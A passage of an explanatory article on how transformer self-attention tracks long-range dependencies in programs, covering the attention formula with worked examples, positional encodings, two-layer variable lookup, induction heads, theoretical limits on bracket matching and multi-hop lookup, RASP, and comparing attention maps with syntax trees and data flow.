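# How transformer attention tracks long-range dependencies in programs

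## How self-attention connects distant parts of a program

A transformer is a neural network that processes text as a sequence of small units called tokens and computes a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. Self-attention moves information from one token's vector to another's. Nearly all the large language models that write, complete and repair software today are transformers. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the architecture for machine translation. Most earlier systems that used attention added it to a recurrent network, which reads text one step at a time, whereas the transformer uses attention without recurrence.

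Parts of a program often depend on code far away. A programmer may set a variable near the top of a file and use it several hundred lines later, where nothing nearby repeats its value. A model that completes or checks the later line needs information from the earlier one. In a standard transformer, only self-attention can move that information, because every other part of the network processes each token separately.

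### A four-line example

```python
x = 7
name = "Ada"
print(name)
print(x + 1)
```

The last line prints 8. To predict that, or even to tell whether adding 1 to `x` makes sense, a reader has to look back past two lines that don't involve `x`.

A model receives this program as a sequence of tokens. If every name, number, string, symbol and line break counts as one token, the program has 19. The first `x` is token 1, the `7` is token 3, and the `x` on the last line is token 16. Real tokenizers divide text less neatly. Most use variants of byte-pair encoding, according to *From Where Words Come* (2026). This procedure builds a vocabulary by repeatedly merging pieces of text that often occur side by side. A common word such as `print` may end up as a single token, while a longer identifier such as `max_value` may be split into several, so a model may have to match several tokens to recognise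 the same variable. The pieces often don't line up with the units of the language's grammar. *TokDrift* (2025) rewrote programs to change their tokens but not their meaning, and this affected all nine code models in the study, including the larger ones.

The program also has a grammatical structure that the row of tokens doesn't show. A parser, the part of a compiler that analyses grammar, turns the text into an abstract syntax tree (a syntax tree for short), which shows how the parts nest. The last line becomes a node for the function call, whose children are `print` and a node for the addition. The addition node's children are `x` and `1`. *Learning to Represent Programs with Graphs* (Allamanis, Brockschmidt and Khademi, 2017) distinguishes syntax nodes, which stand for grammatical constructions, from syntax tokens, the leaves that hold the text. The two occurrences of `x` are about as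 far apart as they could be in this tree, since the path between them goes up to the root of the whole program and back down.

Data flow connects them. A data-flow edge links the place where a variable gets its value to a place that uses that value. Guo, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *GraphCodeBERT*, call this relation "where-the-value-comes-from". The example has one such edge from the `x` on line 1 to the `x` on line 4, and another from `name` on line 2 to `name` on line 3. Two occurrences of the same name don't always have an edge between them. Guo and colleagues give a function in which `x` occurs four times, and the last occurrence takes its value from the second or the third, depending on how the program runs, but never from the first. In a loop, as Allamanis and colleagues point out, the last write to a variable can appear later in the text than the use that depends on it.

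A long-range dependency exists when the correct reading of one token depends on another far away in the text. The `7` and the final `x` are only thirteen tokens apart, but a programmer could insert a thousand unrelated lines between them and the data-flow edge would stay the same. Compilers can miss mistakes about such dependencies. Allamanis and colleagues found a bug in the database project RavenDB where a test fetched an object into a variable called `first` and then, on the next line, checked an older variable, `clazz`, a second time. The line compiled because `clazz` was in scope and had a suitable type. Only the way the surrounding code used the two variables showed which one belonged there.

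### The attention formula

An attention head is one unit of self-attention, with its own learned matrices. For each token the head multiplies the token's current vector by three of these matrices and obtains three shorter vectors. The query encodes what to search for, the key encodes what the token can be found by, and the value holds what the token will pass on. The head then computes

`Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d_k) V`

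Q, K and V are tables that hold the queries, keys and values, one row per token. Kᵀ is K with its rows and columns swapped, so QKᵀ contains the dot product of every query with every key, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries. A large dot product means a good match. Dividing each dot product by √d_k, where d_k is the number of entries in a query or key, gives the attention scores. The softmax function turns each row of scores into attention weights, which are between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. It does this by raising the constant *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results in that row. Multiplying the weights by V gives a weighted average of the value vectors for each token.

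Suppose a head matches variable names, and the query comes from the final `x` in the example. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose also that the head can attend to only four earlier tokens and that d_k is 4, so the divisor is 2. The query and the key of the first `x` are both (2, 2, 0, 0). The key of `name` is (0, 1, 0, 0), and the keys of `=` and `7` have zeros in their first two positions.

| Earlier token | Query · key | Score | *e* to the score | Attention weight |
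|---|---|---|---|---|
| `x` (line 1) | 8 | 4 | 54.6 | 0.92 |
| `name` | 2 | 1 | 2.7 | 0.05 |
| `=` | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.02 |
| `7` | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.02 |

The exponentials add up to 59.3, and 54.6 divided by 59.3 is 0.92. (The rounded weights add up to 1.01.) The head's result is therefore 0.92 times the value vector of the first `x`, plus small amounts of the other three value vectors. An attention map is the table of all the weights one head produces on one input, with a row for every token.

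Without the divisor, the scores here would be 8, 2, 0 and 0, and the first weight would be 0.997. Vaswani and colleagues reason that if the entries of queries and keys are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d_k. With 64 entries, a typical dot product is around 8 in size, and the division brings it back to around 1. They suspected that large scores push the softmax into a region where it hardly responds to small changes, which leaves too little gradient for training.

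The softmax also never gives an earlier token a weight of exactly zero, so the weights on irrelevant tokens add up. If a thousand tokens scored 0 instead of two, the same score of 4 would give the first `x` a weight of only 0.05, and the head would need a score of about 9.4 to get back to 0.92. A token that gets most of the weight in a short snippet can therefore get very little in a long file. This is one of several limits on attention that theorists have made precise.

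### Direction and order

Models that generate code learn by predicting the next token, which would be pointless if they already had access to it. A causal mask therefore blocks attention to later tokens. Yang, Watson and colleagues (2025) define the mask in *The Transformer Cookbook* as a change to the attention scores. If the key's token comes after the query's, the score becomes minus infinity, which the softmax turns into a weight of zero. Each token can then receive information only from itself and earlier tokens. In the example, the `7` can receive information from the `x` to its left, but the `x` on line 1 can never receive information about the `7`, however many layers the model has. Some models have no causal mask. GraphCodeBERT follows the earlier language model BERT in letting tokens receive information from later text too.

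Apart from the mask, the formula ignores token order. If the vectors it compares held only the identity of each token, `x = 7` and `7 = x` would give the final `x` the same keys and values. Models therefore need positional encoding, a way to include each token's place in the sequence in the computation. Vaswani and colleagues added to each token's starting vector a pattern of sines and cosines of its position, with wavelengths from about 6 tokens to about 63,000. They chose this pattern because shifting it by a fixed number of places is a linear operation, which they expected would make it easy for a head to learn a rule such as "attend two tokens back". Later models learned a separate vector for each position instead.

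Most current models use rotary position embedding, or RoPE, which *LeRoPE* (2026) describes as the standard choice. RoPE modifies the queries and keys, not the starting vectors. *Attention Mechanisms Through the Lens of Numerical Methods* (2026) explains that it groups the entries of each query and key into pairs, treats each pair as a point in the plane, and rotates it by an angle proportional to the token's position. A pair is rotated by *i*θ in a query at position *i* and by *j*θ in a key at position *j*, so the dot product depends on their positions only through the difference, (*i* − *j*)θ. A gap of thirteen tokens therefore has the same effect at the top of a file as at the bottom. Each pair has its own θ. With 64 entries and a base constant of 10,000, the fastest pair turns by one radian per token, and the slowest needs about 47,000 tokens for a full turn. The fast pairs can separate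 neighbouring tokens, while the slow ones change little over the length of a function.

Model designers have not completely settled on one way to encode position. *Position Encoding in Transformers* (2026) lists open models that use a method called ALiBi instead of RoPE, such as BLOOM and Falcon. Others, including DeepSeek and GLM-5, apply rotation to only part of each query and key. Kimi K3 has no explicit positional encoding, and another component of the network supplies the order implicitly.

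### Many heads and one shared stream

A transformer is a stack of blocks, each with an attention layer and a feed-forward layer, a small network that processes each token's vector separately. Each layer reads the vector, computes something and adds the result to the vector instead of overwriting it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. They describe it as a communication channel because it does no processing itself and all layers exchange information through it. The stream has hundreds of numbers per token in small models and tens of thousands in large ones, while a single head often works with 64 or 128. Different heads can therefore write to different parts of the stream without disturbing one another, and what a head writes stays there until a later layer removes it. For example, the stream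 at the position of the `7` can hold the fact that the token is a 7 along with anything that heads have brought in from other tokens.

Each attention layer contains several heads that run in parallel, because a single head produces only one weighted average per token. At the final `x`, a model may need to retrieve the variable's value from line 1 and also keep track of the bracket after `print`, which it will soon have to close. A single head that attends to both places blends them, while two heads can fetch them separately. The 2017 model had vectors of 512 numbers and used eight heads of 64, which took about as much computation as one full-width head. Yang and colleagues note that single-head attention can in principle emulate multi-head attention, so the benefit of several heads has more to do with convenience and learning than with what the model can compute. In practice heads often seem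 to specialise, as Vaswani and colleagues remarked of their own model.

Within an attention head, the queries and keys determine how much weight each token gets. Separately, the value matrix and a further output matrix determine what information the head moves from those tokens. The output matrix converts the weighted average into the form the head adds to the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues illustrate this split with a thought experiment in which a model is run once to record all its attention weights, then run again with those weights frozen. If the model has only attention layers, and ignoring a rescaling step, the output of the second run is a linear function of the input tokens, so the rest of the model's complexity lies in how it computes the attention weights.

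Elhage and colleagues found that this split has an odd side effect in models with a single attention layer. If a head attends to "keep" and makes both "in mind" and "at bay" more likely, it must also make "in bay" and "at mind" more likely, because what it copies from "keep" does not depend on which word it is attending from. The split also matters when reading attention maps, which record only where a head attends. The weights in each row must add up to 1, so a head that finds no match must still attend to something, often the first token of the text. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. Elhage and colleagues observed that the value vectors at these tokens tend to be small, so a head can give a token a large weight while copying almost no information from it.

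### Why distance costs so little

Any two tokens are one attention step apart. The model compares the query of the final `x` directly with the key of every earlier token, so the path between two tokens has the same number of operations whether 13 or 3,000 tokens separate them.

A recurrent network, by contrast, keeps one running state and computes each new state from the previous one and the next token. If a definition stands 3,000 tokens before its use, the information has to survive 3,000 updates, each of which also adds new information to the state. The longest path a signal must travel grows in proportion to the length of the text in a recurrent layer but stays constant in a self-attention layer. Vaswani and colleagues, who made this comparison, argued that shorter paths make long-range dependencies easier to learn. Recurrent networks are also slow to train because, as *Deep Learning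 for Physicists* (2026) explains, they must compute each state before starting the next, whereas a transformer can process all positions of a training text at once.

A drawback of self-attention is that the number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length. A text of 3,000 tokens has nine million query–key pairs, though the causal mask rules out about half. Vaswani and colleagues also acknowledged that averaging many values together loses resolution, which they meant multiple heads to offset. A short path between tokens only makes a connection possible. Training still has to produce queries and keys that match in the right places, and for variables a single match is not enough.

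### Why looking up a variable takes two heads

A head in the worked example put 92% of its attention on the `x` in line 1, but it failed to find the value of `x` because it copied only another `x`. Adding layers does not help a head that attends to that position, because the `7` comes later and the causal mask blocks information from later tokens. The head would have to attend to the `7` instead. But in the first layer, the key of the `7` depends only on the token and its position, so nothing in it links the `7` to `x`. A head could learn to attend exactly thirteen tokens back, but this would fail on nearly every other program.

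Two heads in successive layers can solve the problem.

1. In an earlier layer, a head at the position of the `7` looks two tokens back, finds `x`, and writes that name into the residual stream at the position of the `7`. The vector there now holds both the number and the name it belongs to.
2. In a later layer, another head builds its query from the final `x` and its keys from the names that the earlier head has written. The query matches the key at the position of the `7`. The head's value matrix picks out the number, and the head writes it into the residual stream at the final `x`.

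From then on, the vector at the final `x` includes the information that `x` is 7, and later layers can use it. *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* (Wu, Geiger and Millière, 2025) compares the residual stream in such cases to a computer's addressable memory, where a variable's name leads to a location that holds its value. The comparison is apt, except that the model has to learn the addressing.

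Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, found what looks like this arrangement in a small model they trained on Python. Their test programs set a variable called `current` to either an empty set or an empty string, and the model later had to choose between `.add`, which suits a set, and `+=`, which suits a string. After inspecting the network, they concluded that a head in layer 4 copies the name `current` onto the token that creates the set or string, and that a head in layer 6 matches the later `current` to that name and brings the information forward. A group of connected components that carries out a task like this is called a circuit.

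The lookup becomes harder when the program assigns to `x` twice. After `x = 7` and then `x = 9`, both numbers carry the name `x` and match the query equally well, so the later head returns an even blend of the two. Yang and colleagues show how to favor the more recent match by hand, by adding a tiny bonus to the scores of later positions and making the softmax sharp enough for the bonus to decide. This works for straight-line code but not for branches and loops, where the most recent assignment in the text may not be the one that took effect.

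The best-known case of two heads working in sequence is the induction head, which Elhage and colleagues found in small models with two attention layers but not in models with one. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes it as completing the pattern [A][B] … [A] with [B]. A head in an earlier layer copies into each token the identity of the token before it. The induction head then attends to a position whose preceding token matches the current one, and makes the model more likely to predict the token at that position next. Because the rule does not depend on what A and B are, it also works on repeated sequences of random tokens, which Olsson and colleagues use to identify induction heads in larger models.

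In the four-line program, an induction head would help at `print` on the last line, where it would correctly promote an opening bracket because one followed the previous `print`. At the bracket, it would wrongly promote `name`, which followed the previous opening bracket. At the final `x`, it would promote `=`, the token that followed `x` on line 1. Variable lookup thus has the same two-step structure as induction but needs different matching. Information about the name has to be copied past the equals sign to the value, and the match should follow assignments regardless of the neighbouring tokens.

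*One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) proves that a one-layer transformer can perform induction only if its size, measured as heads times vector length times bits of precision, grows at least in proportion to the input length. With two layers, the number of heads and the vector length can stay fixed, and only the precision has to grow, with the logarithm of the input length. Elhage and colleagues mention another two-step design, for models that keep positions in the residual stream. The model retrieves the position of the earlier occurrence, then attends to the position a fixed distance after it. The attention maps for this design would look different.

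Researchers mainly use three techniques to find out which method, if either, a trained model uses. Ablation removes a component's output, or replaces it with an average, to test how the model's predictions change. For example, removing the head that writes `x` onto the `7` should leave the model unable to retrieve the value of `x`. Activation patching replaces an internal vector with the one from a run on a changed input. A researcher might run the program again with `x = 3`, copy the vector at the position of the `3` to the position of the `7` in the original run, and check whether the model now predicts that the last line prints 4. A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a property, such as the current value of `x`, from a model's internal vectors. A successful probe shows that the vectors contain the information, but not that the model uses it.

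## What theory says attention can and cannot track

A two-step lookup can find the value of `x` in a four-line program. Theorists have proved results that partly answer whether the lookup still works in a long file, across nested brackets or along a chain of assignments. Each proof is about an idealised transformer, so its conclusion may not hold for a real model that doesn't meet its assumptions.

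### Competition from other tokens

Suppose the token that a head needs has a score of *s*, and *n* other tokens have a score of 0. The needed token then gets a weight of

`e^s / (e^s + n)`

This is why the score of 4 in the worked example was enough in a short program but far too low among a thousand tokens. A weight of 0.9 requires a score *s* of ln *n* + 2.2, which is about 9.1 for 1,000 competitors and 13.7 for 100,000. Every tenfold increase in competitors adds 2.3 to the required score.

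Distance does not appear in the formula. At the end of a 3,000-token file, a head has to pick one token out of about 3,000, whether the definition is on the first line or a few lines up. Moving the definition closer would therefore not help, although shortening the file would.

Positional encoding can change this. ALiBi subtracts a penalty from each score in proportion to distance. In the standard version with eight heads, the smallest penalty is 1/256 per token, so a token 1,000 places back loses 3.9 from its score. With rotary encoding, the effect depends on which pairs of entries produce the match. In the earlier example with 64 entries, the slowest pair keeps 92% of its contribution to the score over 3,000 tokens, while the fastest may add to the score at one distance and subtract from it three tokens further back. A head can therefore match names over thousands of tokens with little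 loss of score if training has encoded the names in the slow pairs.

A model could also learn larger scores, but the range of those scores is limited. In *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) proved that if all of a head's scores for *n* tokens lie within a range of width δ, no token's weight can exceed *e*^δ / *n*. They also proved that δ has a fixed upper limit in any trained transformer with a finite vocabulary, so every weight must shrink towards zero as the text grows. In one experiment, they trained a single head to find the largest of up to 16 items. Its attention was sharp for sets of that size but spread out as they repeatedly doubled the number of items.

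How much this matters depends on the head. Veličković and colleagues gave two of Google's Gemma models a Python file of about 4,000 tokens and measured the range of scores in every head, which averaged 5.69 in one model and 5.82 in the other. A head with a range of 5.7 can give a single token among 4,000 at most about 7% of its attention. The widest ranges were 14.78 and 32.74, and either one allows a head to give a single token more than 99% of its attention. The heads with the widest ranges could therefore single out one definition in a file of that length, but an average head could not.

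One remedy is to multiply the scores by a factor that grows with the length of the text. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers*, analysed a simplified model and found that the factor should grow as the logarithm of the length. If the factor is smaller, all the token vectors collapse towards a single direction, and if it is larger, tokens stop exchanging information. This result supports the scaling used in the Qwen models and in YaRN, a method for extending models to longer texts. Hayase and Karakida (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention*, showed that the right factor depends on how many tokens score close to the highest, which is why earlier analyses disagreed. By that reasoning, a file full of similar names such as `x1`, `x2` and `x3` should need a larger factor than a file of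 distinct ones.

Logarithmic scaling improves simple lookups much more than variable tracking. *Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures* (2026) compared a full-attention model with and without this scaling. At 64,000 tokens, scaling raised the model's accuracy at finding a single planted item from 1% to 100%. On a variable-tracking task, accuracy rose only from 0% to 21%, and even at 16,000 tokens it was 19%. Competition among tokens seems to explain most of the lookup failure, but something else must be limiting variable tracking.

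### Nested brackets

Brackets in code can be nested, so to close one correctly, a model must identify the most recent unclosed bracket. In `f(a[i], g(x)`, the next closing bracket must be round to match the `(` after `f`. Theorists study this problem with Dyck languages, whose strings contain only correctly balanced brackets.

Hahn (2019), in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, proved that a transformer of fixed size cannot handle strings of nested brackets if they can be arbitrarily long and deep. His stronger result assumes hard attention, in which each head copies from only the highest-scoring token. For any such network, it is possible to fix a small share of the tokens so that they draw the heads' attention and the output depends on only a bounded number of the other tokens, however long the string is. Hahn applies this to strings that start with many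 opening brackets and end with many closing ones. The middle still determines whether the string balances, but the output depends on almost none of it, so the network must get some strings wrong.

Hahn proved a weaker limit for ordinary softmax attention, which is that changing one token in a text of *n* tokens changes the network's final vector by at most an amount proportional to 1/*n*. If the choice between `)` and `]` depends on one distant bracket, the model's confidence in the right answer must fall as the text grows. The result does not limit accuracy, because the model is still correct if it gives the right bracket only a slightly higher probability. Hahn points out that proving an equally strong limit on accuracy would settle a major open problem in complexity theory.

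The proof also assumes that the network's operations are smooth, so they can't magnify a tiny difference. Hahn's theorems also apply to parity, the task of telling whether a string of bits has an odd number of 1s. In *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, Chiang and Cholak (2022) constructed a transformer that does this task with perfect accuracy. They then got around the smoothness assumption by adding layer normalisation, the rescaling step found in nearly all transformers, which let them make the transformer's confidence as high as they liked.

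Real code rarely needs unlimited depth, and a limit on depth makes the problem much easier. *Self-Attention Networks Can Process Bounded Hierarchical Languages* (Yao, Peng and colleagues, 2021) gives two constructions for brackets nested at most *D* deep. The first uses hard attention and *D* + 1 layers. Each layer matches the innermost remaining pairs and removes them from consideration, which exposes the pairs around them. The second uses softmax attention and needs only two layers, whatever *D* is. The second construction processes the brackets of `f(a[i], g(x)`, which are `( [ ] ( )`, as follows.

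1. A head in the first layer attends equally to all brackets so far, counting +1 for an opening bracket and −1 for a closing one. The result is the nesting depth divided by the number of brackets. The rest of the layer removes the divisor, leaving depths of 1, 2, 1, 2 and 1.
2. At the last bracket, where the depth is 1, a head in the second layer attends to the most recent opening bracket that also has depth 1. This is the first `(`, so the next closing bracket must be `)`.

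Gao and colleagues found a similar averaging step in their sparse Python model.

Both constructions need numbers precise enough to tell every position apart, so the number of bits must grow with the logarithm of the input's length. Yao and colleagues proved that hard attention needs at least this growth, even for brackets nested two deep. The requirement is modest, since 16 bits can distinguish 65,536 positions. *Characterizing the Expressivity of Local Attention in Transformers* (2026) finds a boundary at the same depth. A logic it uses to describe such models can define brackets nested one deep but not two.

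Trained networks do learn to match brackets when the nesting depth is bounded. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) trained models with two layers and one head per layer on 20 types of bracket nested up to 10 deep. The models were right 98.2% to 100% of the time on pairs at least 10 positions apart. Much longer strings are harder. Yao and colleagues trained networks on strings of up to 700 tokens and tested them on strings of up to 1,400. Networks with the original sinusoidal position encoding or learned position vectors failed to generalise, while those given the position as a single steadily rising number stayed almost perfect. All had enough layers for the task, so the difference lay in the positional encoding.

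### Chains of assignments

A variable may get its value from another variable, which got it from a third. The last line of this program is four hops from the number it prints:

```python
a = 5
b = a
c = b
d = c
print(d)
```

The obvious method follows one hop per layer. In layer 1, a head copies the name on the left of each equals sign onto the token on the right, as in the two-head lookup. In layer 2, the `d` in the last line attends to the token that carries the name `d` and retrieves `c`. Layer 3 retrieves `b`, layer 4 retrieves `a`, and layer 5 retrieves `5`, so a chain of *k* hops takes *k* + 1 layers.

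A faster method shortens the whole chain at once. Layer 1 works as before, but from layer 2 on, every line looks up its own source. In the table, d → c means that the model has stored, on the line that assigns `d`, that `d` takes its value from `c`.

| Line | After layer 1 | After layer 2 | After layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| `a = 5` | a → 5 | a → 5 | a → 5 |
| `b = a` | b → a | b → 5 | b → 5 |
| `c = b` | c → b | c → a | c → 5 |
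| `d = c` | d → c | d → b | d → 5 |

In layer 2, the fourth line combines d → c with c → b and gets d → b. In layer 3, it combines d → b with b → 5, which the second line has computed by then. The `d` in the last line can then retrieve `5` in layer 4. This saves only one layer here, but each extra layer doubles the number of hops the model can follow, so a chain of 16 hops needs 6 layers instead of 17. However, the model has to shorten the chains of all the variables before it is clear which one the program will use.

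In *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) proved that doubling works for a closely related task, *k*-hop induction. In the string `baebcabebdea`, the previous `a` is followed by `b`, so the one-hop answer for the final `a` is `b`. The `b` before that one is followed by `c`, so the two-hop answer is `c`. They constructed a transformer that solves the task with ⌊log₂ *k*⌋ + 2 layers (the brackets mean rounding down), one head per layer, and vectors whose length does not grow with *k*. They also showed that a network that is narrow compared with *k* cannot solve it with far fewer layers, assuming a well-known conjecture in parallel computing that no fast method can distinguish one large ring of connected points from two rings of half the size.

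Transformers learned the fast method in training, at least on short inputs. Sanford and colleagues trained them on 100-token strings over a four-letter alphabet. Four-layer networks handled up to about 4 hops, five-layer networks up to 8, and six-layer networks up to 16, the longest chain tested. Many of the attention maps matched intermediate steps of the construction. A recurrent network, by contrast, needs either *k* layers or, for a fixed *k*, a state that grows in proportion to the length of the text. Some forms of attention that need less computation have the same weakness, but *k*-hop lookup still takes only about log *k* layers with the approximate attention in *Fast attention mechanisms* (2025).

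Later work extends the doubling result to graphs. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) constructs *k*-layer networks that look ahead 1 + 2^(*k*−3) steps, so six layers reach 9 steps and seven reach 17. The construction uses attention without a causal mask, and its vectors grow with the number of points in the graph.

Limits that do not rest on a conjecture are harder to prove. *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (2024) proved the first such limit for causal transformers with any constant number of layers. It shows that *L* layers cannot compose a sequence of *L* functions if the product of heads, vector length and bits of precision is at most *n* to the power 2^(−4*L*), where *n* is the length of the text in tokens. For two layers and a text of a million tokens, this threshold is about 1.06, so the theorem rules out no practical model. Each function also takes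 two inputs, which makes the task harder than following a chain. According to *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025), a comparable bound for plain *k*-hop lookup still seems to be an open problem.

The number of layers therefore probably doesn't stop a large model from following ordinary code. A model with 32 layers could cover 31 hops at one per layer, or more than two billion if the number of hops covered doubled with each layer. It could also write out intermediate steps, which would spread the chain over several passes. But training may not produce either method in a form that works on real programs.

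### Variable names the model has never seen

Programmers invent names, and a model should treat `total_v2` like any other variable even if the name never occurred in its training data. Boix-Adserà, Saremi and colleagues studied when transformers can do this in *When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?* (2023). One of their tasks uses two templates, `α=1;β=-1;print(α)` with the answer +1 and `α=1;β=-1;print(β)` with the answer −1. The training programs replace α and β with lower-case letters and the test programs use upper-case ones, so memorising names does not help.

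A transformer can provably learn any finite set of such templates and apply them to unseen names, given enough training examples and enough variety in the names. The average error shrinks as both increase. An ordinary fully connected network cannot do this, however much data it gets. The transformer can because attention compares tokens with one another, and the same test for whether two tokens are equal works for any name.

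The theorem makes strong assumptions. The network has a single attention layer and is infinitely wide, and training adjusts only its final layer while everything else stays random. General variable lookup needs two attention layers, but one is enough here because the program's layout is fixed and the network only has to check whether the printed name matches the first name or the second. The proof does not cover programs with a new layout or names that the tokenizer splits into several pieces.

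Producing an unseen symbol is harder than recognising one. If the program is `R="F";A="Z";print(R)` and `F` never occurred in training, the model has to output a token it has never had to predict. Boix-Adserà and colleagues proved that transformers with very long vectors fail even at copying a single unseen symbol, though the proof covers only an attention layer at the start of training. They fixed this by adding one trainable number to each head, which lets the head easily pass on an exact copy of what it attends to. A second number makes it easy for tokens to attend to identical tokens. With these changes, the networks needed about a tenth of the data on several tasks. Unseen tokens are rare in code because real tokenizers build new names from familiar pieces, but the result shows that standard attention has no built-in tendency to copy.

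### RASP, a programming language for attention

Such constructions are easier to write as programs than as tables of weights. RASP, which Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav introduced in *Thinking Like Transformers* (2021), is a small language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. `select` compares every query with every key and produces a table of true and false entries, much like an attention map. `aggregate` then averages the values that each row selects. For example, if a row selects the first two of the values 10, 20 and 30, the result is 15 (Smolensky, Fernandez and colleagues, *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks*, 2025). All other operations work on each position separately, as a feed-forward layer does.

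With a causal mask, the two-head variable lookup takes two lines:

```
name  = aggregate(select(indices, indices - 2, ==), tokens)
value = aggregate(select(name, tokens, ==), tokens)
```

The first line performs the same operation as the earlier head, and the second line the same operation as the later one. The second line uses the first line's result, so the program needs two attention layers. Weiss and colleagues trained transformers on several tasks and found that RASP programs helped predict how many layers and heads the transformers needed. A compiler called Tracr can turn a subset of RASP into the weights of a working transformer.

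A RASP program proves that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) uses short programs in a restricted version, RASP-L, as a guide to what transformers learn easily. Another variant, C-RASP, can only count how many earlier positions meet a condition. *Knee-Deep in C-RASP* (2025) proves that C-RASP and fixed-precision transformers can solve the same problems at every depth, and that each additional layer makes new problems solvable.

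*Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) compared seven such theories with trained models, and none predicted all the results. Predictions that a task is hard were right much more often than predictions that it is easy. For example, Chiang and Cholak constructed a transformer that solves parity exactly, but the trained networks could not even fit their training data. The opposite error, predicting that a task is hard when transformers can learn it, is more relevant to programs. C-RASP predicts that *k*-hop induction is hard, because its heads average over earlier tokens and cannot choose among them by content. Small transformers learned the task anyway and still solved it on inputs longer than those in training. A theory that leaves out matching by content will underestimate how well transformers can look up variables.

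### One task, many attention maps

If a trained network matches brackets by Yao and colleagues' two-layer construction, its second layer should attend from each position to the most recent unclosed bracket, which is the top of the stack that a parser would keep. *How Can Self-Attention Networks Recognize Dyck-n Languages?* (Ebrahimi, Gelda and Zhang, 2020) reported attention maps that fit this description.

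*Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) showed that such maps are neither necessary nor typical. It considered two-layer transformers in which the first layer has labelled each bracket with its type and depth. Under mild conditions, the network can predict perfectly at every length only if the contributions of each matching pair of brackets cancel in the second layer's output. In `( [ ] ( )`, the square pair and the round pair cancel, leaving the first `(`. The rest of the network can then determine which bracket to close. Many attention patterns satisfy this condition, including uniform attention, whose map is the same for any text of the same length. Wen and colleagues also trained networks with attention fixed to be uniform, and these reached more than 99% accuracy.

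Ordinary training also produced a wide variety of attention maps. Wen and colleagues trained two-layer networks with one head per layer on two types of bracket nested up to four deep, starting from 40 random initialisations. All the networks reached at least 97% accuracy on strings like those in training. The sum of squared differences between the entries of two maps averaged 2.20 for networks with positional encoding and 2.27 for those without, compared with 2.85 for random maps. Networks with similar accuracy therefore had maps nearly as different as random ones. The variation fell to 0.24 when the researchers fixed the first layer's output in one particular form, so much of it comes from how the computation is divided between the layers.

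For code models, this means that the lack of a head linking closing brackets to opening ones is not evidence that a model has lost track of its brackets, and finding such a head doesn't prove that the model relies on it. High accuracy doesn't reveal which algorithm a model uses either. The networks that Wen and colleagues trained on strings of fewer than 28 tokens were far from perfectly accurate on strings of 400 to 500 tokens, which suggests that they had not learned a general method. Their accuracy on the longer strings improved when the researchers added a training penalty that pushed matching pairs towards cancelling.

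These were tiny networks trained on an artificial language, and models trained on real code may have less freedom. Wen and colleagues accept that readable attention patterns can emerge. They object to interpreting a single head or weight matrix in isolation, but this objection does not apply to work that traces how a particular model's components act together.

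## Comparing attention maps with syntax trees and data flow

The tiny networks that Wen and colleagues trained could have very different attention maps and still match brackets. Models trained on real code may be more regular. Anyone who can run such a model can check this, because a parser gives the correct syntax tree and data-flow edges for every program. Researchers made most of these comparisons between 2022 and 2024, on models that are small and old by today's standards.

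### How the comparison works

The usual method has five steps.

1. Run the model on a program and record one head's attention map.
2. Where the tokenizer has split a word into pieces, average over the pieces, so that the map has one row and one column per word or symbol.
3. Keep every pair of tokens whose attention weight is above a threshold.
4. Parse the program and list the pairs of tokens that the syntax tree or the data flow links.
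5. Count how many of the kept pairs are on that list.

Wan, Sui and colleagues (2022), in *What Do They Capture?*, define a head's alignment score as

`p = Σ 1[α_ij > θ] · f(i, j) / Σ 1[α_ij > θ]`

α_ij is the attention weight from token *i* to token *j*, and θ is the threshold. The expression in square brackets is 1 if true and 0 if false. The function *f* is 1 if the two tokens are linked, which Wan and colleagues define as having the same parent in the syntax tree. Both sums run over all pairs of tokens in all programs.

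This score is the head's precision, the share of kept pairs that are correct. Linked pairs that the head misses do not affect precision, but they lower recall, the share of all linked pairs that the head keeps. The F-score, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), is high only if both are high.

The following program has ten tokens, not counting the line break.

```python
x = 7
if x: print(x)
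```

The tokens in each of these groups share a parent: `x`, `=` and `7` in the assignment; `if`, `x` and `:` in the conditional; and `(`, `x` and `)` in the function call. Excluding neighbouring tokens leaves three syntax links: the first `x` with `7`, `if` with `:`, and `(` with `)`. There are also two data-flow edges, from the first `x` to each later `x`. Suppose a head produces the weights below and gives the rest of its attention to a special start token, which is excluded from the count.

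| From | To | Attention weight | Link |
|---|---|---|---|
| `)` | `(` | 0.55 | syntax |
| last `x` | first `x` | 0.25 | data flow |
| `:` | `if` | 0.20 | syntax |
| middle `x` | first `x` | 0.15 | data flow |
| `7` | first `x` | 0.10 | syntax |
| `print` | `=` | 0.08 | none |

The result depends heavily on the threshold.

| Threshold | Compared with | Pairs kept | Correct | Precision | Recall | F-score |
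|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | syntax | 1 | 1 | 100% | 33% | 0.50 |
| 0.3 | data flow | 1 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| 0.05 | syntax | 6 | 3 | 50% | 100% | 0.67 |
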